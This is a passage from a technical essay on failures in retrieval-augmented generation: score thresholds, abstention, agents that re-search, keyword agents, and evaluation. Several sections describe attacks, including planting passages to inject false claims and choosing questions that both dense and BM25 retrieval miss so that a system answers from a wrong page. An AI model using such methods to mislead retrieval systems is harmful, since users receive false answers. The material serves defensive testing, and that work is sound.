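Some systems drop chunks whose similarity to the question is below a threshold, and abstain if nothing is left. A threshold can't recover a missed chunk. Suppose the five wrong chunks score between 0.61 and 0.66 and the parking page scores 0.60. Any threshold high enough to remove all five also excludes the parking page. At best, the system abstains instead of giving a wrong answer.

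A threshold often can't do even that, because the chunks that outrank the right one tend to have acceptable scores. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that make the system abstain when they find unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on about 1% of ordinary questions, two of the detectors caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when one of the five passages was planted, but none of 96 when there were five planted passages per question. One planted passage probably stands out from the rest, while several similar ones look normal together. An ordinary miss resembles the second situation, since the results are five genuine chunks on one topic with similar scores. Dado and colleagues found a weak correlation between the spread of scores and the benefit of retrieval, which also suggests that score patterns are an unreliable way to detect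 a miss.

A model that reads the chunks gives a better signal. Joren and colleagues had a small model judge whether the chunks were sufficient to answer the question, then combined that judgement with the main model's confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. The operator can choose the cutoff, so a medical product can abstain more often than a shopping assistant. After a miss, abstaining denies the attacker a false answer, but it doesn't retrieve the missing fact.

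A system might also ignore the retrieved chunks and let the model answer from memory. Dado and colleagues found that, on one set of questions that each required two passages, retrieval made more than 30% of the answers worse. They also found that deciding for each question whether to use retrieval worked better than always using it. Answering from memory doesn't help with questions about private rules that the model never saw in training.

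### Agents that search again

In adaptive RAG, the language model acts as an agent that can read the results and search again before answering. This should help if the model detects that the results don't answer the question, for example when a question about taxis returns five pages on hotels.

On simple lookups, letting the model reword the question can substantially improve retrieval. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared an agent with single-pass search on real Google queries, using embeddings for both. Single-pass search had an nDCG of 43.7, and searching with a hypothetical answer instead of the question (HyDE) scored 43.9. The agent, which chose whether and how to reword the question, scored 51.7. On financial questions, however, it did slightly worse than single-pass search (43.2 against 45.3).

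Searching again helped much less than rewording. In the study's tests on financial and English-language questions, the agent repeated its search in only 10% of cases, and on average 53% of the documents came back unchanged. An ordinary reranker did better on both sets. The agent also used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the fixed pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long.

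Thakur and colleagues let models search up to two more times when the models judged the first five chunks insufficient. Average accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The first search had already fetched the chosen chunk for 91% of the answerable questions, which left little room for improvement. On the questions without an answer, the share of correct abstentions fell from 56% to 46%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 70% to 53%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first responded that it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment can't show whether the extra text, the new searches or the request to judge the evidence caused the decline.

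Searching again after a miss might help an attacker. If the first search misses the taxi deadline and the second finds another plausible page about expenses, the system can give a false answer instead of harmlessly declining to answer.

### The same embedding, asked again

An agent's repeated searches are far from independent. If one search misses 40% of a certain group of facts, four independent searches would all miss only 2.6% of the time. In practice, the parking page's embedding is the same in every attempt, and "taxi receipt deadline", "time limit for taxi claims" and "late expense submission" all lead to the part of the embedding space where the expenses pages are. A search for bicycle storage would find the right page, but the agent has no reason to try it.

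Several studies found that later searches can fail to make up for a poor first one. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) examined 175 search histories and reports cases in which the first rounds returned passages on a neighbouring topic and later rounds kept returning them, even when the agent worded its queries very differently. When no round found a relevant passage, the model improvised an answer from what it had. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. The top 100 results of a single search contained 70% of those papers, and the agents found almost none of the other 30%. About two thirds of the right papers an agent saw came from its first search, which used the question as written.

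*Keep It InMind* (2026), a paper on AI agents' memory, states the argument in general form: "Iteration cannot rescue a search whose every query issues from the same blind representation." That is a little too strong for document search, because rewording sometimes works. In one *ScholarCatalyst* example, a follow-up search found a paper that the first search had ranked below 100th. An agent could also guess that travel rules might be on a page about parking, but it would have to do so before seeing any evidence for it.

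These tasks are harder than looking up a deadline, and nobody has published an experiment that takes simple facts a dense search misses and counts how many an agent recovers with the same embedding model. The available evidence suggests that an agent helps most when the question's wording caused the miss. A typing error, useless detail or two questions in one can put the question's vector in the wrong place, and an agent can fix each of them. Rewording helps much less when the problem is the chunk's own vector, as with a minor fact on a page about something else.

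Better retrievers still help agents that can search repeatedly. *Agentic-R* (2026) compares retrievers used by the same search agent. A retriever trained for such agents beat one designed for single-pass RAG by about two points on questions that need one fact and about three points on those that need several. This suggests that repeated search can't make up for every miss.

### Agents that search by keyword

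An agent can avoid relying on the shared embedding if it has a second kind of search. Many coding agents use grep, a program that lists every line containing a given piece of text. A grep search for "taxi" finds the sentence on the parking page whatever else the page is about. Grep doesn't rank its results, so a low rank can't exclude the sentence, though the agent may miss it if there are too many matches to read.

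In *Keyword search is all you need*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that had only keyword tools with a standard single-pass system that used embeddings and retrieved up to five chunks. Both used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On five small collections of technical papers and essays, the agent's answers scored on average 91% as high as the standard system's. The ratio was lowest, at 80%, on a collection of essays and close to 100% on two technical collections. On company filings, the agent did better than the standard system, with 30% or 33% of answers correct (the paper gives two conflicting averages) against 24%. The results don't show whether the two systems failed on the same questions.

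Sen and colleagues gave newer agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, either grep or embedding search to answer 116 questions about details from long past conversations. When the results appeared directly in the prompt, grep scored higher with all ten combinations of model and agent program, by 2 to 23 points. When the program wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten. GPT-5.4 with grep fell from 93% to 55%, so the way an agent receives its results can matter more than the search method. In one of the programs, every agent started with 15 results from embedding search, so grep scores from that program don't come from keywords alone.

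Keyword agents do badly when the question and the documents share few words. In *ScholarCatalyst*, an agent that had to write its own grep commands found only 8% of the relevant papers that the ordinary retriever had covered. *A-RAG* (2026) gives an agent both keyword and semantic search. Its keyword tool matches text literally, and the agent is instructed to use terms of one to three words. A search for "cab" would therefore miss a document that uses only "taxi", so the agent has to search for both. Current language models know such synonyms and can correct most spelling mistakes, so an agent can avoid much of the damage that a synonym does to plain BM25.

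The agent's judgement is then another weak point. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), agents that had only word-based search sometimes tested a familiar but wrong candidate. GPT-5.5 tended to drop the candidate and return to the clues in the question, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about it. An attacker could exploit this persistence with a question that suggests a plausible wrong lead. But such questions may not transfer well between agents. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that different agents fail on largely different questions, so an attacker needs to test questions on the same agent the target uses, not just the same embedding model.

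### Choosing questions against both parts

An attacker who learns that a product combines dense and lexical retrieval will stop asking about rare names in their exact spelling and look for questions that both searches miss. One example is "How late can I ask for the money back for a cab?", which asks about a poorly embedded fact without using the words that BM25 could match. An attacker with a copy of the system can run each question through both searches and keep it if the right chunk ranks low in both lists, or if one search finds the chunk but fusion pushes it out of the top k.

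Misspellings also weaken the lexical half, but an agent can correct them. Vocabulary that only the organisation uses is harder to defend against. Suppose the parking page says that "Category C journeys" lapse after 45 days and never uses the word "taxi". A new employee would ask about taxis. BM25 has no word to match, an embedding model can't connect Category C to taxis, and a reranker may score the page low even if it is retrieved. An agent with a keyword tool could still find the answer in two steps if another page defines Category C as taxis and minicabs. If the definition isn't in the collection, or a scanning error has garbled it, more searching won't help. Adding the missing explanation to the page before indexing would help, and both ARGUS and contextual retrieval are based on this idea.

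Adding BM25 greatly improves results for questions about rare names, so a tester who asks only those might wrongly conclude that the blind spot is gone. A more informative test is to ask for each fact in three ways: in the document's own words, in everyday synonyms, and in the words of someone who hasn't read the document. For every question, the tester records the right chunk's rank in the dense list, in the BM25 list, and after fusion and reranking. If the chunk is near the top of either list but missing from the top of the final results, fusion or reranking pushed it down, and reserved places or a longer candidate list may fix the problem. If it is far down in both lists, reordering won't help, and the operator has to change the chunk itself.
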